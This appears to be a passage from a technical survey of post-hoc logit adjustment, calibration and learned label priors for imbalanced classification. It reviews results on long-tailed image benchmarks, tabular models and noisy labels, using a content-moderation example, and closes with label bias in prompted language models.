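If a network exaggerates the prior, so that z(y) = s(y) + a · log π(y), the best strength is 1 + a, even if the network is not overconfident in the usual sense. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* provides some evidence of such exaggeration. On their training images, its ordinary networks gave rare labels less probability on average than those labels' share of the data, by 13% on one large image collection and 72% on a small one with 100 labels. A best strength above 1 can therefore come from overconfidence or an exaggerated prior, and the balanced error alone is not enough to tell them apart.

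### Errors that differ between labels

Suppose a model's logits are correct except that the one for "hateful" is always too low by 1. For a post that is equally likely to be offensive or hateful, the model gives 73% to "offensive" and 27% to "hateful", ignoring "benign". A temperature of 2 changes this to 62% and 38%, but no temperature makes the two equal. Temperature also doesn't change the order of the labels, so it can't put "hateful" first when the model wrongly ranks it below "offensive".

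Changing τ scales a shift that is proportional to each label's log prior, so it can correct the logits only if their errors happen to follow the same pattern. With two labels, only the gap between the two logits needs correcting, and some value of τ gives the right shift unless the labels are equally common. With three or more, a value that corrects the error for "hateful" may make the error for "offensive" worse.

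Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, measured this kind of error by comparing a model's average predictions with the true label proportions. Even on new images from the same source as the calibration data, temperature scaling left large systematic differences. Their remedy, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adds a constant b(y) for each label:

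calibrated logit of y = z(y)/T + b(y).

The method fits T and all the constants together on held-out labelled examples, again by minimising the cross-entropy loss. In the example above, a constant of +1 for "hateful" would correct the model completely. With two labels, the method is the same as Platt scaling, an older calibration technique.

The constants remove the systematic differences because fitting them makes the average prediction on the calibration data equal the label frequencies exactly, which temperature scaling does not guarantee. The derivative of an example's penalty with respect to b(y) is p(y), the probability the model gives label y, minus 1 if y is the correct label. At the minimum, these derivatives sum to zero over the calibration set, so the probabilities given to label y add up to the number of examples that carry it.

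Alexandari and colleagues tested the calibration methods by changing the label frequencies of test sets, estimating the new frequencies with EM and correcting the outputs. The table shows the median gain in accuracy, in percentage points, with their largest samples. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it covers the strongest shift they tried. The retina photographs are labeled with five grades of diabetic eye disease, and the shift raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%.

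| Calibration before the correction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.5 | 24.9 | 2.1 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 5.8 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Vector scaling | 5.8 | 24.5 | 3.7 |

Vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and constant. On CIFAR-100, a single temperature was enough, which suggests that plain overconfidence was the main fault. On the retina photographs, most of the improvement came from the constants. The constants mattered even more for estimating label frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the median squared error in the estimated ratios ρ(y)/π(y) was 7.95 thousandths without calibration, 6.93 with a temperature and 0.22 with the constants added.

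Fitting the constants requires examples of every label. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of calibration methods, explains that calibration sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so a calibrator must be simple to avoid overfitting. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a calibration set of 5,000 posts contains about ten hateful ones, and the constant for "hateful" depends on those ten. If the set contains none, the best-fitting constant is minus infinity.

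*Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) proposes a flexible method whose size does not grow with the number of labels. It passes every logit through the same learned function, which is designed to be strictly increasing so that the predicted label stays the same. Keeping the predicted label is an advantage for general calibration, but it means the method cannot fix the example above, where the wrong label has the highest logit.

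### The experiments that revived the method

In 2021, Menon and colleagues tested post-hoc logit adjustment on photographs and on the two round clouds of artificial points mentioned earlier. For the artificial data, they trained linear classifiers on 10,000 points, tested them on 10,000 more, and repeated this 100 times. Logit adjustment came close to the best possible balanced error at a suitable strength. But this test involves little miscalibration, because when both clouds have the same round shape, the true log-odds are a linear function of the inputs. A linear classifier can therefore learn the exact posterior, and a strength of 1 should be about right.

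The photographs are a harder test because deep networks are often miscalibrated. CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT are "long-tailed" versions of the CIFAR sets, meaning that they have a few common labels and many rare ones. In both, the most common label has 100 times as many images as the rarest. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 labels with 5 to 1,280 training images each, and iNaturalist has 8,142 species with 2 to 1,000 each. The table gives the balanced error on test images, averaged over five runs.

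| | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| Post-hoc, τ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Post-hoc, best τ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Log prior in the training loss, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

At strength 1, the correction lowered the balanced error by 3.4 to 4.7 points on all four sets, without tuning or extra training. The gain was not limited to weak networks, since the error also fell from 34.4% to 30.2% with a larger network trained for longer on iNaturalist.

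The row for the best τ is less reliable. Menon and colleagues describe this τ as the best possible value, report only test errors for it and mention no validation set. They therefore seem to have chosen τ on the same images they used to measure the error, which makes the result look better than a user could expect. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10-LT, where tuning gained 3.5 points, because choosing one number on 10,000 test images cannot produce a gain that large. On the other three datasets, tuning gained between 0.1 and 0.3 points, and choosing τ on the test data could account for much of that.

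### Newer results on the best strength

*Generalised Balanced Softmax* studied the strength of the correction when the log prior is built into the training loss. On most of its data sets, a strength other than 1 gave the highest average recall. Tuning the strength raised average recall from 79.0% to 81.4% on the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 and from 51.1% to 51.6% on ImageNet-LT.

The paper also reports a full series of strengths for Places-LT, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of places.

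| Strength | Common labels | Rare labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35.5% | 20.4% | 29.6% |
| 1.2 | 35.5% | 23.8% | 30.6% |
| 1.3 | 34.9% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| 1.4 | 33.1% | 26.1% | 30.1% |
| 1.6 | 31.2% | 29.4% | 30.2% |

From 1.2 upward, increasing the strength barely changes the average over all labels but steadily moves recall from the common labels to the rare ones. The researchers chose 1.3 because it had the highest recall on the test images, so these tuned results have the same weakness as those of Menon and colleagues. The researchers repeated the training five times and found statistically significant gains on the larger sets, but a significance test does not correct for choosing the strength on the test data.

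Some recent models need no tuning of the correction's strength. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a network for tables of data. Its developers train it once on a vast number of synthetic data sets, and its weights stay fixed when a user supplies labelled rows along with the row to classify. Among the thresholds tested, balanced accuracy (1 minus the balanced error) was highest at about the rare label's share of the supplied rows, which corresponds to a strength of 1.

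This threshold raised average balanced accuracy from 71.0% to 79.3% across 11 two-label data sets in which the rare label made up 5% to 30% of the supplied rows. Discarding rows of the common label until both labels were equally frequent gave 77.9%. Repeating rows of the rare label lowered balanced accuracy to 62.1%.

McDowell and colleagues attribute the success of the simple threshold to the network's calibration. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies well when the supplied rows were balanced, but favoured the common label when they were not. They always tested on balanced data, so even an exact posterior for unbalanced rows would have favoured the common label. Their result is therefore what the theory predicts for a model with c close to 1. The best strength may well be higher for a photograph classifier trained hundreds of times on the same images.

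### Rescaling the classifier's weights

Weight normalisation is easy to confuse with logit adjustment because both change the last layer of a trained network to help rare labels. Weight normalisation usually divides each label's weights in that layer by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) raised to a power τ. If the layer has no bias terms, this divides the label's logit by the same number. A temperature also divides logits, but it uses one number for all labels.

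The method relies on common labels having longer weight vectors than rare ones. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* offers a partial explanation of how such a difference arises. Take a network at the very start of training that gives every label the same probability and computes the same positive features for every input. Its first update to a label's weights is then proportional to

(number of labels) × (examples with this label) − (all examples).

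For the moderation data set with 100,000 posts, the formula gives +170,000 for benign, −76,000 for offensive and −94,000 for hateful, so the weights for benign rise and those for the two rarer labels fall. The formula covers only this simplified starting point, but it suggests how rare labels can end up with negative logits.

Subtraction can make the classifier predict such a label, but division cannot. For example, if a hateful post gets a logit of 2 for benign and −1 for hateful, subtracting the log priors gives 2.1 and 2.9, so the prediction becomes "hateful".

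The lengths of the weight vectors also depend on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights in response to errors. Menon and colleagues trained the same network on the long-tailed CIFAR sets with two common optimisers. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, common labels had longer weight vectors. With Adam, length was either unrelated to label frequency or greater for rarer labels, although the balanced error was similar. Normalising the weights of the networks trained with Adam therefore did not help correct the imbalance.

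Weight normalisation can still work well after tuning. On iNaturalist, it raised the balanced error from 38.7% to 48.1% at τ = 1, but lowered it to 34.1% at the best τ. On ImageNet-LT, its best error was 49.4%, slightly below the 49.6% for logit adjustment. The case for subtraction is that it has a derivation, does not depend on the optimiser in this way, and gives reasonable results without tuning.

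### Putting the prior into the training loss

The logit-adjusted loss uses the same log prior, but during training and with the opposite sign. For an example with correct label y, the penalty is the usual minus log probability, with the softmax applied to

f(y) + τ · log π(y),

where f(y) is the logit the network computes. At inference, the classifier uses f(y) alone. With τ = 1, the loss is lowest when f(y) + log π(y) equals the log posterior up to a constant, which makes f(y) the logit of the balanced posterior. Since the loss supplies the prior as a fixed term, the network does not have to learn it.

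The effect on a single example is large. Leaving aside the third label, suppose the network gives a hateful training post equal logits for "hateful" and "benign". In ordinary training, the probability of "hateful" is then 50% and the penalty is 0.69. With priors of 2% for "hateful" and 90% for "benign", the adjusted loss uses a probability of 2.2%, and the penalty is 3.83. To reduce the penalty to 0.69, the network must raise the "hateful" logit to 3.8 above the "benign" logit.

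Menon and colleagues expect adding the log prior during training to give the same result as subtracting it afterward for models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. Deep networks can settle on different solutions, so the choice of loss can change the features they learn. In the 2021 experiments, the training-time version beat the post-hoc version at strength 1 on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

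*Generalised Balanced Softmax* compared the methods again in 2026. The table shows average recall over all labels, where higher is better. Balanced Softmax is another name for the logit-adjusted loss at strength 1.

| | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.9% | 22.7% | 64.7% |
| Weight normalisation | 49.9% | 29.7% | 68.8% |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 50.3% | 29.2% | 69.5% |
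| Logit-adjusted loss, τ = 1 | 51.1% | 29.4% | 69.4% |
| Logit-adjusted loss, tuned | 51.6% | 30.1% | 70.2% |

All four methods improve greatly on ordinary training. The post-hoc version and the loss at strength 1 differ by at most 0.8 points, which is about how much the loss's results varied between training runs. A team that already has a trained network therefore gives up little by correcting its outputs instead of retraining with the loss, though a team that has yet to train one has a slight reason to prefer the loss.

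### What shifting the logits cannot repair

Post-hoc adjustment moves the boundaries between labels but doesn't change the network's features. On one of the 11 tables McDowell and colleagues used, moving the threshold raised TabPFN-2.5's balanced accuracy from 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, to just 50.4%. Accuracy on the worse label rose from 0.1% to 23.5%, but only because the model now spread its predictions over both labels.

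Improving a network's features can help far more than tuning the strength of the adjustment. On ImageNet-LT, *Generalised Balanced Softmax* gained 0.5 points by tuning the strength of the adjusted loss. Adding contrastive learning raised average recall from 51.1% to 56.2% with the strength unchanged at 1. Contrastive learning trains a network to give images similar features if they share a label and distinct features if they don't. Rare labels are likely to have the worst features. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks compressed the features of rare labels into a very small region, where they are hard to tell apart.

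#### Scores that rest on a few examples

A network may memorise the few training examples of a rare label without learning what they have in common. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, an ordinary network's recall on the rare labels of ImageNet-LT was nearly half as high on test images as on training images, while its recall on common labels was high on both. The most extreme data set in that paper has 1,203 kinds of objects, some with a single training image. Recall on its rare labels was 0.3% with ordinary training and only 3.3% with the tuned adjusted loss.

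Small errors in a rare label's probability also matter more. Alsulaimawi derives how an error in the posterior carries over to the likelihood ratio. If the true probability is P and the estimate is P + ε, the relative error in the ratio is

ε / [P · (1 − P − ε)].

An estimate of 51% for a true 50% makes the ratio 4% too high, while an estimate of 3% for a true 2% makes it 52% too high. Alsulaimawi finds this somewhat reassuring because the ratio is most accurate near 50%, where decisions are closest. That is true for a model trained on balanced data, but if only 2% of the training posts were hateful, the corrected boundary lies at 2%, in the region where errors in the estimate distort the ratio most.

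The adjustment a label needs also depends on more than its frequency. *Class-attribute Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed two Gaussian classes with different spreads. The best adjustment depended on both spread and frequency, and a rare label needed a larger adjustment when its examples were widely scattered. Tuning a separate adjustment for each label would account for this, but it risks overfitting the rare labels. The paper's method instead computes all the adjustments from a few properties of each label, such as its frequency and error rate, so only a handful of numbers need tuning.

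#### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

The argument that cross-entropy training yields the posterior relies on many training posts looking alike to the model, some with one label and some with another. But a large network can often tell every training post apart, so each post forms its own group, in which its label has a 100% share. The penalty is then lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 100%, whatever the true posterior, and the network can approach this by making its logits ever larger. The factor c grows with the logits but the log prior does not, so a correction of 3.8 between "hateful" and "benign" changes little if logits typically differ by 20.

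Multiplying the penalty on rare labels by a large weight, a classic remedy for imbalance, also fails for such a network. Narasimhan and Menon (2021), in *Training Over-parameterized Models with Non-decomposable Objectives*, point out that a penalty near zero stays near zero after multiplication. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images until almost no training errors remained. Weighting one label more heavily had little effect on the weighted accuracy on new images, while the logit-adjusted loss improved it substantially. They acknowledge that their theory covers only very large samples and does not explain why the adjusted loss helps on small ones.

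Post-hoc correction can still work on these networks if its strength is tuned on held-out data. Narasimhan and Menon tuned a separate multiplier for each label's probability on a balanced validation set of 5,000 images to raise the lowest recall of any label. On CIFAR-10-LT, that recall rose from 56.3% to 71.1%, close to the 73.1% from repeated training with an adjusted loss. On CIFAR-100-LT, where each label had about 50 validation images, the lowest recall rose from 0% to 10.3%, but average recall fell from 43.4% to 27.9%. Training with the adjusted loss gave a lowest recall of 10.7% and an average of 38.9%. Tuning multipliers for that model too reduced its lowest test recall to 6.8%, because the multipliers overfitted the validation images.

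## Measuring the label distribution a model has learned

Post-hoc logit adjustment subtracts the log of a label prior, usually each label's share of the training examples. A network's outputs can imply a different label distribution. Suppose 2% of the training posts are hateful, but the moderation model's average predicted probability of "hateful" on new posts of the same kind is only 1%. Subtracting the log of 1% instead of 2% would raise every post's "hateful" logit by another 0.69, roughly doubling the odds of that label.

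A model's effective prior is the mean probability it gives each label over inputs from the training distribution. Computing it requires no labels. If the model's outputs are the true posterior, the effective prior equals the training prior, because averaging p(y|x) over all inputs gives p(y). Any difference between the two beyond sampling noise therefore means that the outputs differ from the true posterior.

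The inputs have to come from the training distribution, or the average will reflect the inputs instead of the model. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* took a network trained on balanced photographs and averaged its predictions over the long-tailed images of ImageNet-LT. The common labels got an average probability only about 10% below their share of those images. Most of the images did show common labels, so this high average doesn't mean the network had learned to prefer them.

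### When the effective prior equals the label counts

The derivative used above for calibration constants also applies to the bias terms in a network's last layer. For each label, the derivative of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to the bias term is

(average probability of the label) − (share of examples with the label).

At the minimum it is zero, so on the training set the effective prior equals the label shares exactly.

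Actuaries call this equality the balance property, because it makes a fitted model's total price match the total losses in the data. In *The Balance Property*, Wüthrich (2026) credits Nelder and Wedderburn with the result for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. He stresses that the property depends only on the fitting procedure, not on how the data arose.

Several common practices break the equality.

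| Practice | What happens to the average prediction |
|---|---|
| Penalising large bias terms | It usually moves towards equal labels |
| Stopping training early | The derivative may not have reached zero |
| Augmentation (training on cropped or flipped images) | It matches over the altered images, not necessarily over the originals |
| Resampling | It matches the label shares in the resampled data |
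| Label smoothing | It matches the average smoothed target |
| Logit-adjusted loss | It matches only while the log prior is still added to the logits |
| Averaging over new data | Nothing forces it to match |

Some of these effects are large for rare labels. With a penalty of (λ/2) · b(y)² on each bias term, the average probability at the minimum is the label's share minus λ · b(y). If λ is 0.0005 and a rare label's bias term is −3, its average probability is 0.15 percentage points above its share. A label with a share of 0.1% would then have an average probability of 0.25%. When 2% of posts are hateful, label smoothing of 10% with three labels raises the average target for "hateful" to 5.1%. Penalties on the other weights leave the average probability equal to the label's share, as long as the bias terms are unpenalized and training reaches the minimum.

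Insurers have encountered this problem in practice. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that neural networks and boosted trees generally underestimated total claims, even on their training data. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) links such bias to early stopping. That paper and *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) both rescale the predictions to correct the average.

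Image classifiers can give rare labels less probability on average than their share of the training images. The shortfall grows with the imbalance. On CIFAR-100, *Generalised Balanced Softmax* measured a shortfall of 29% when the most common label had 10 times as many images as the rarest, 59% at 50 times and 72% at 100 times. A penalty on the bias terms would normally raise the averages for rare labels, so it probably isn't the cause.

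The derivative can be near zero despite a 72% shortfall because it depends on the absolute gap. Each of these labels makes up less than 0.2% of the images, so the gap is under 0.15 percentage points and barely affects training. But the correction uses logarithms, and a 72% shortfall lowers the logarithm by 1.27. Replacing the counts with the measured averages would therefore give such a label a considerable extra boost.

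Averaging predictions over the training images can be misleading if the network has memorised them. Such a network gives each correct label a probability near 100%, so its averages match the label frequencies in the training set, whatever it predicts for new images. Alexandari and colleagues avoid this by averaging over held-out data.

### What the measured prior can recover

The platform from the evasion example shows what the effective prior adds. Before anyone evades detection, 10% of posts are hateful, and a cue appears in 80% of hateful posts and 10% of benign ones. Suppose a network trained on these posts always underestimates the log-odds of "hateful" by 1. It outputs 25% for posts with the cue and 0.9% for posts without it, while the true probabilities are 47% and 2.4%. Its average output is 4.9%.

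| Prior subtracted for "hateful" | Corrected, with the cue | Corrected, without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label counts, 10% | 75% | 8% |
| Effective prior, 4.9% | 86% | 15% |
| Exact value, 3.9% | 89% | 18% |

The effective prior removes most but not all of the error. A constant shift in the log-odds hardly changes probabilities close to 0 or 1, so it changes the average probability by a smaller factor than it changes the odds. If the inputs determined the label completely, the average would stay at 10% and couldn't be used to measure the learned prior.

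When the training label shares are known, a better remedy is to shift the intercept until the average prediction equals the observed average, a standard insurance practice that Wüthrich describes. In the example, this raises the log-odds by exactly 1, and subtracting the counts then gives the exact balanced posterior. Besides the shares, the method requires only unlabelled held-out inputs. It works perfectly here because the error is the same for every post, but it would not correct overconfidence.

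Using the wrong prior can cause larger errors when a team also estimates the deployment prior with EM. If the platform has not changed and EM starts from the 10% label share with this network, its estimate falls to zero, because the network's outputs are lower than a 10% prior would imply. If EM starts from 4.9%, the first round returns 4.9% and it stops, correctly leaving the outputs unchanged. Alexandari and colleagues proved more generally that, with enough data and no shift, EM converges to the prior it began with if and only if that prior is the model's average prediction. When they used label frequencies instead, EM performed poorly unless the calibration method had a constant for each label, and sometimes made the results worse.

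### Prior2Posterior

In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) proposed subtracting the log of the effective prior instead of the log label shares. For a network with ordinary training, they estimate this prior as the average prediction over the training set. They multiply its logarithm by a strength tuned on held-out data. The table gives accuracy on balanced test images and expresses training imbalance as the ratio of the most common label's count to the rarest label's.

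| Data set | Imbalance | No correction | Label counts | Measured prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 91.87% | 92.61% | 92.82% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 100 | 82.31% | 83.82% | 84.14% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 200 | 77.02% | 78.29% | 79.43% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 64.34% | 65.85% | 65.95% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 47.58% | 52.93% | 53.42% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 200 | 43.39% | 48.68% | 49.61% |

The measured prior did better in every comparison, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the margin grew with the imbalance, as expected from the shortfalls above. However, most of the improvement on CIFAR-100-LT came from applying any correction at all. The comparison may also favor the new method, because Bhat and colleagues state that they tuned its strength but not whether they did the same for the counts in this table.

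On the larger datasets, correcting with the measured prior raised accuracy from 48.6% to 53.2% on ImageNet-LT and from 66.0% to 71.2% on iNaturalist. Bhat and colleagues give only charts for the correction based on label counts, but they report that the measured prior did better on iNaturalist in all cases. On ImageNet-LT, the measured prior raised accuracy on the rarest labels from 15% to 36% and lowered it on the common ones from 68% to 63%. On iNaturalist, accuracy rose from 61% to 72% on the rarest labels and fell from 76% to 67% on the common ones, so the model became more accurate on the rarest labels than on the common ones. A user who cares about common species might therefore prefer a weaker correction.

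The paper's simplest experiment gave the result that is hardest to explain. It used a single-layer linear classifier trained on two round clouds of points, one with 100 times as many points as the other. Correcting with the measured prior put the boundary very close to the ideal line, while correcting with the label counts left some bias. But a linear classifier with a free bias term, trained to the minimum of its loss, has an effective prior equal to the label counts, so the two corrections should have been identical. The difference must have another cause, such as unfinished training, a missing bias term or the tuned strength of the correction.

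#### What the theorem guarantees

Bhat and colleagues call an adjustment optimal if the adjusted probabilities, averaged over the test inputs, equal the test prior. Write m(y|x) for the model's output, m̄(y) for its effective prior, and p(x) and q(x) for the frequency of an input in training and at deployment. Their theorem concerns

a(y|x) = m(y|x) · [ρ(y) / m̄(y)] · [p(x) / q(x)].

To average over the test inputs, we multiply by q(x) and sum over x. The q(x) cancels, and the sum of m(y|x) · p(x) is m̄(y), which leaves ρ(y).

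The algebra is right, but it never uses the correct posterior. A model that gives every post a 10% chance of being hateful has an effective prior of 10%. Dividing by that prior and aiming for equal labels gives every post a 50% chance, which meets the definition of optimal but is useless for moderation. The theorem is therefore about average label shares. It doesn't show that the measured prior gives better decisions than the label counts, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

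The adjusted values a(y|x) also need not add up to 1 for a given input. In the example with log-odds that are too low by 1, they sum to 1.09 for posts with the cue and 0.92 for posts without it. Rescaling turns them into probabilities, but the guarantee then no longer holds, and the average for "hateful" on balanced data is 47% instead of 50%. Using label counts would give 38%. If the outputs are the true training posterior and label shift holds, the values sum to 1 without rescaling, but the effective prior then equals the training prior. Rescaling doesn't change which label has the highest score, so the accuracy results don't change.

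### Correcting a model that is already balanced

Using the label counts to adjust the logits of a model already trained with the logit-adjusted loss corrects for the training prior twice. Bhat and colleagues found that this lowered their networks' accuracy on ImageNet-LT, which is consistent with the warning from Menon and colleagues.

The warning is about subtracting a prior that the outputs no longer contain. Training with an adjusted loss may leave some preference for common labels, and Bhat and colleagues argue that a team can measure and remove this residual prior.

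The label distribution a model has learned can be estimated in two ways. The first is to average the model's predictions over a balanced validation set, where an unbiased model should give every label the same average probability. Because validation sets are small, the second method uses the training set instead. It adds the log prior back to the logits, averages the resulting probabilities and divides each label's average by its share of the training data. If 2% of training posts are hateful and the average probability of "hateful" is 3%, the model overpredicts that label by a factor of 1.5. On ImageNet-LT, correcting a network that Bhat and colleagues had fine-tuned with the adjusted loss raised accuracy from 53.8% to 54.5% with the training-set estimate, 54.4% with the validation estimate and 54.7% with both combined.

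The largest gain was on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance of 200, where removing the residual prior raised a fine-tuned network's accuracy from 80.75% to 85.77%. This result is evidence against assuming that an adjusted loss removes the whole prior, but it is an outlier. The gain was 1.25 points at an imbalance of 100, and between 0.02 and 0.21 points on CIFAR-100-LT.

Bhat and colleagues also applied the method to twelve existing models for long-tailed data, and all of them improved, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The consistency of these gains is not very impressive, because the strength of the correction is tuned on validation data and a strength of zero leaves the model unchanged. Tuning can reduce accuracy only if the best strength on the validation data does not carry over to the test data. A gain of 1.7 points is still worthwhile for a correction that needs no retraining.

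After removing the residual prior, a user can add a deployment prior as usual. Bhat and colleagues did this on versions of the ImageNet-LT test set in which the training imbalance was reversed and the most common label had 50 times as many images as the rarest. Their fine-tuned network reached 51.1%, and an ordinary uncorrected network reached 27.9%.

A team with labelled validation data can fit the offsets directly instead of inferring them from averages. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* fits one offset per label by maximising the probability of the correct labels on held-out examples. For rare labels, it pulls the fitted offset towards the mean offset of labels with similar frequency. These offsets beat the log prior on most of the paper's nine benchmarks. Calling them estimates of a prior would be misleading, because they correct any constant error in a label's score, whatever its cause.

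### Corrections that depend on the input

No fixed offset can correct every mistake. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* gives the example of a classifier trained on many more cats than leopards. The classifier gives a distant, partly hidden leopard 70% for "cat" and 30% for "leopard", and it gives an actual cat 67% and 33%. Correcting the first prediction requires raising the leopard logit by more than 0.85 relative to the cat logit, but keeping the second correct requires raising it by less than 0.71. The paper proves that when two inputs require contradictory offsets for the same pair of labels, no set of fixed offsets classifies both correctly.

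*Neural Prior Estimation* (Yavari and Moallem, 2026) lets the correction vary with the input. The method adds a small layer on top of the network's features, with one output per label. For each training example, the loss acts only on the correct label's output and always pushes it up. Common labels get more pushes, so their outputs grow larger, until regularisation stops them. At inference, the method subtracts these outputs from the logits, so it never needs the label counts.

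To see how the outputs relate to the log prior, Yavari and Moallem analysed a simplified case in which all examples of a label share one output η. With N examples and regularisation strength λ, the best output satisfies

η · (1 + e^η) = N/λ.

For large N/λ, a label's output is close to log(N/λ) − log log(N/λ). The first term is the log count, which logit adjustment needs, but the second makes the correction too weak. With λ = 1, labels with 5,000 and 50 examples get outputs of 6.6 and 2.8, a gap of 3.8, while the log prior would give a gap of 4.6.

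The method does about as well as counting. Yavari and Moallem compared it with ordinary logit adjustment on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT at three levels of imbalance. With one extra layer, it had higher mean accuracy in four of six comparisons under one training recipe and in none under another. With sixteen extra layers, it had higher mean accuracy in five and four of the six, respectively. But the extra layers also change how the network learns its features, so these gains don't show that the estimate of the prior improved.

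A label prior is the probability of a label before the input is seen, so a correction that varies with the input can't be one. Yavari and Moallem agree that they are not defining a new prior and call their correction a learned surrogate for the part of the logits that reflects label frequency. But on CIFAR-100-LT, it overestimated the frequency of labels whose examples had widely scattered features, so it reflects more than label frequency. Because the extra layer is linear, a user can merge it into the last layer after training, which changes that layer's weights as well as its biases. The result is a different linear classifier, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that it is the balanced one.

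The correction also worked better when scaled down, whereas a log prior for calibrated outputs would need no scaling. For image segmentation, which labels every pixel, Yavari and Moallem trained the extra layer on top of frozen networks. On retinal photographs, subtracting the layer's full output raised accuracy on blood vessel pixels from 75% to 95%, but it marked so many other pixels as vessels that the average Dice score, a measure of overlap with the correct areas, fell from 89.8% to 86.3%. Multiplying the correction by 0.2 raised the score to 90.5%. On a dataset with 150 categories, the full correction cut one network's overlap score from 44% to 12%, and a factor of 0.1 recovered most of the loss.

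An input-dependent correction can still be useful because it fixes errors in the posterior that adjusting the prior cannot. It should be judged by its accuracy on new data. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* added a correction that depends on the competing labels. This correction gained little over fixed offsets on the long-tailed image benchmarks, where there seems to be little for it to fix, but much more on several text tasks and on rare-disease diagnosis.

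### When the recorded labels are wrong

A network learns from the labels annotators recorded, including their mistakes. The posterior and prior it learns are therefore those of the recorded labels, as *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (Akhtar et al., 2026) points out.

Random labeling mistakes make rare labels look much more common than they are. Suppose 90% of posts are benign, 8% offensive and 2% hateful, and one label in five is wrong, with both wrong labels equally likely. The recorded shares become 73%, 15.6% and 11.4%, and only about one in seven posts labeled hateful is actually hateful. For a post that is certainly benign, a perfectly trained network outputs 80%, 10% and 10%, because annotators would label such posts in those proportions.

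| Certainly benign post | Benign | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with the recorded shares | 42% | 25% | 34% |
| Corrected with the true shares | 12% | 18% | 70% |

If a team found the true shares through an audit and subtracted those instead, it would label this post hateful. The recorded shares are the better choice here because they match what the network learned. The effective prior, measured from the network's outputs, would reflect the recorded shares automatically.

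Even so, correcting with the recorded shares does not produce the correct balanced posterior. For example, a post might have true probabilities of 45% benign, 40% offensive and 15% hateful. The correction would give "hateful" 58% if there were no label errors, but with them it gives "offensive" 51% and "hateful" 37%, which changes the predicted label. With only two labels and equal error rates in both directions, the correction would still choose the right label, though with the wrong probability.

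Akhtar and colleagues measured how much label noise weakens the correction when the logit-adjusted loss uses the recorded class counts. On CIFAR-10-LT, randomly replacing 20% of the labels reduced the recorded imbalance ratio from about 100 to 13, and replacing 40% reduced it to under 6. The adjusted loss still beat ordinary training on this dataset, with a balanced error of 45.7% versus 50.6% at 20% noise. On CIFAR-100-LT, its balanced error was 2.9 points lower than that of ordinary training with clean labels, but slightly higher at both noise levels.

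Their own method keeps the recorded prior in the training loss but limits the influence of any example whose label strongly contradicts the network's prediction. It had the lowest balanced error in all six noisy settings, averaging 70.0% against 72.3% for the plain adjusted loss, which did better overall on clean labels. It still performed poorly on the rarest labels, with a recall of 0.06% on the rarest third in a dataset with 200 labels and 40% noise.

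## Correcting label bias in prompted language models

A prompted language model can sort posts into benign, offensive and hateful without training on labelled posts, so there are no label counts from which to estimate a prior. The model usually still favours some labels whatever the post contains. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate this preference and subtract its logarithm, just as post-hoc logit adjustment subtracts the log prior. The methods differ mainly in the inputs they use for the estimate.

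### Reading a language model as a classifier

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To use it as a classifier, a user writes a prompt that contains instructions, perhaps some labelled examples, and the post, and that ends where the label should go. The user then takes only the probabilities of the label words and rescales them to sum to 100%, so 30% for "Yes" and 50% for "No" become 37.5% and 62.5%.

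Reading label probabilities from a model's output can go wrong for mundane reasons. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first check how much probability the label words receive in total. For one model, the total was 0.000 because the prompt stopped before a marker that the model places ahead of its answers, yet the highest-scoring labels still looked plausible. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) find that a model may split the word "toxic" into "to" and "xic", so a program that checks only for the whole word as the first token misreads correct answers.

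In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found three causes of GPT-3's preference for certain labels. The model favoured words common in its pre-training text, labels that were frequent among the examples in the prompt, and labels near the end of the prompt. On texts divided equally among 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". When a prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative.

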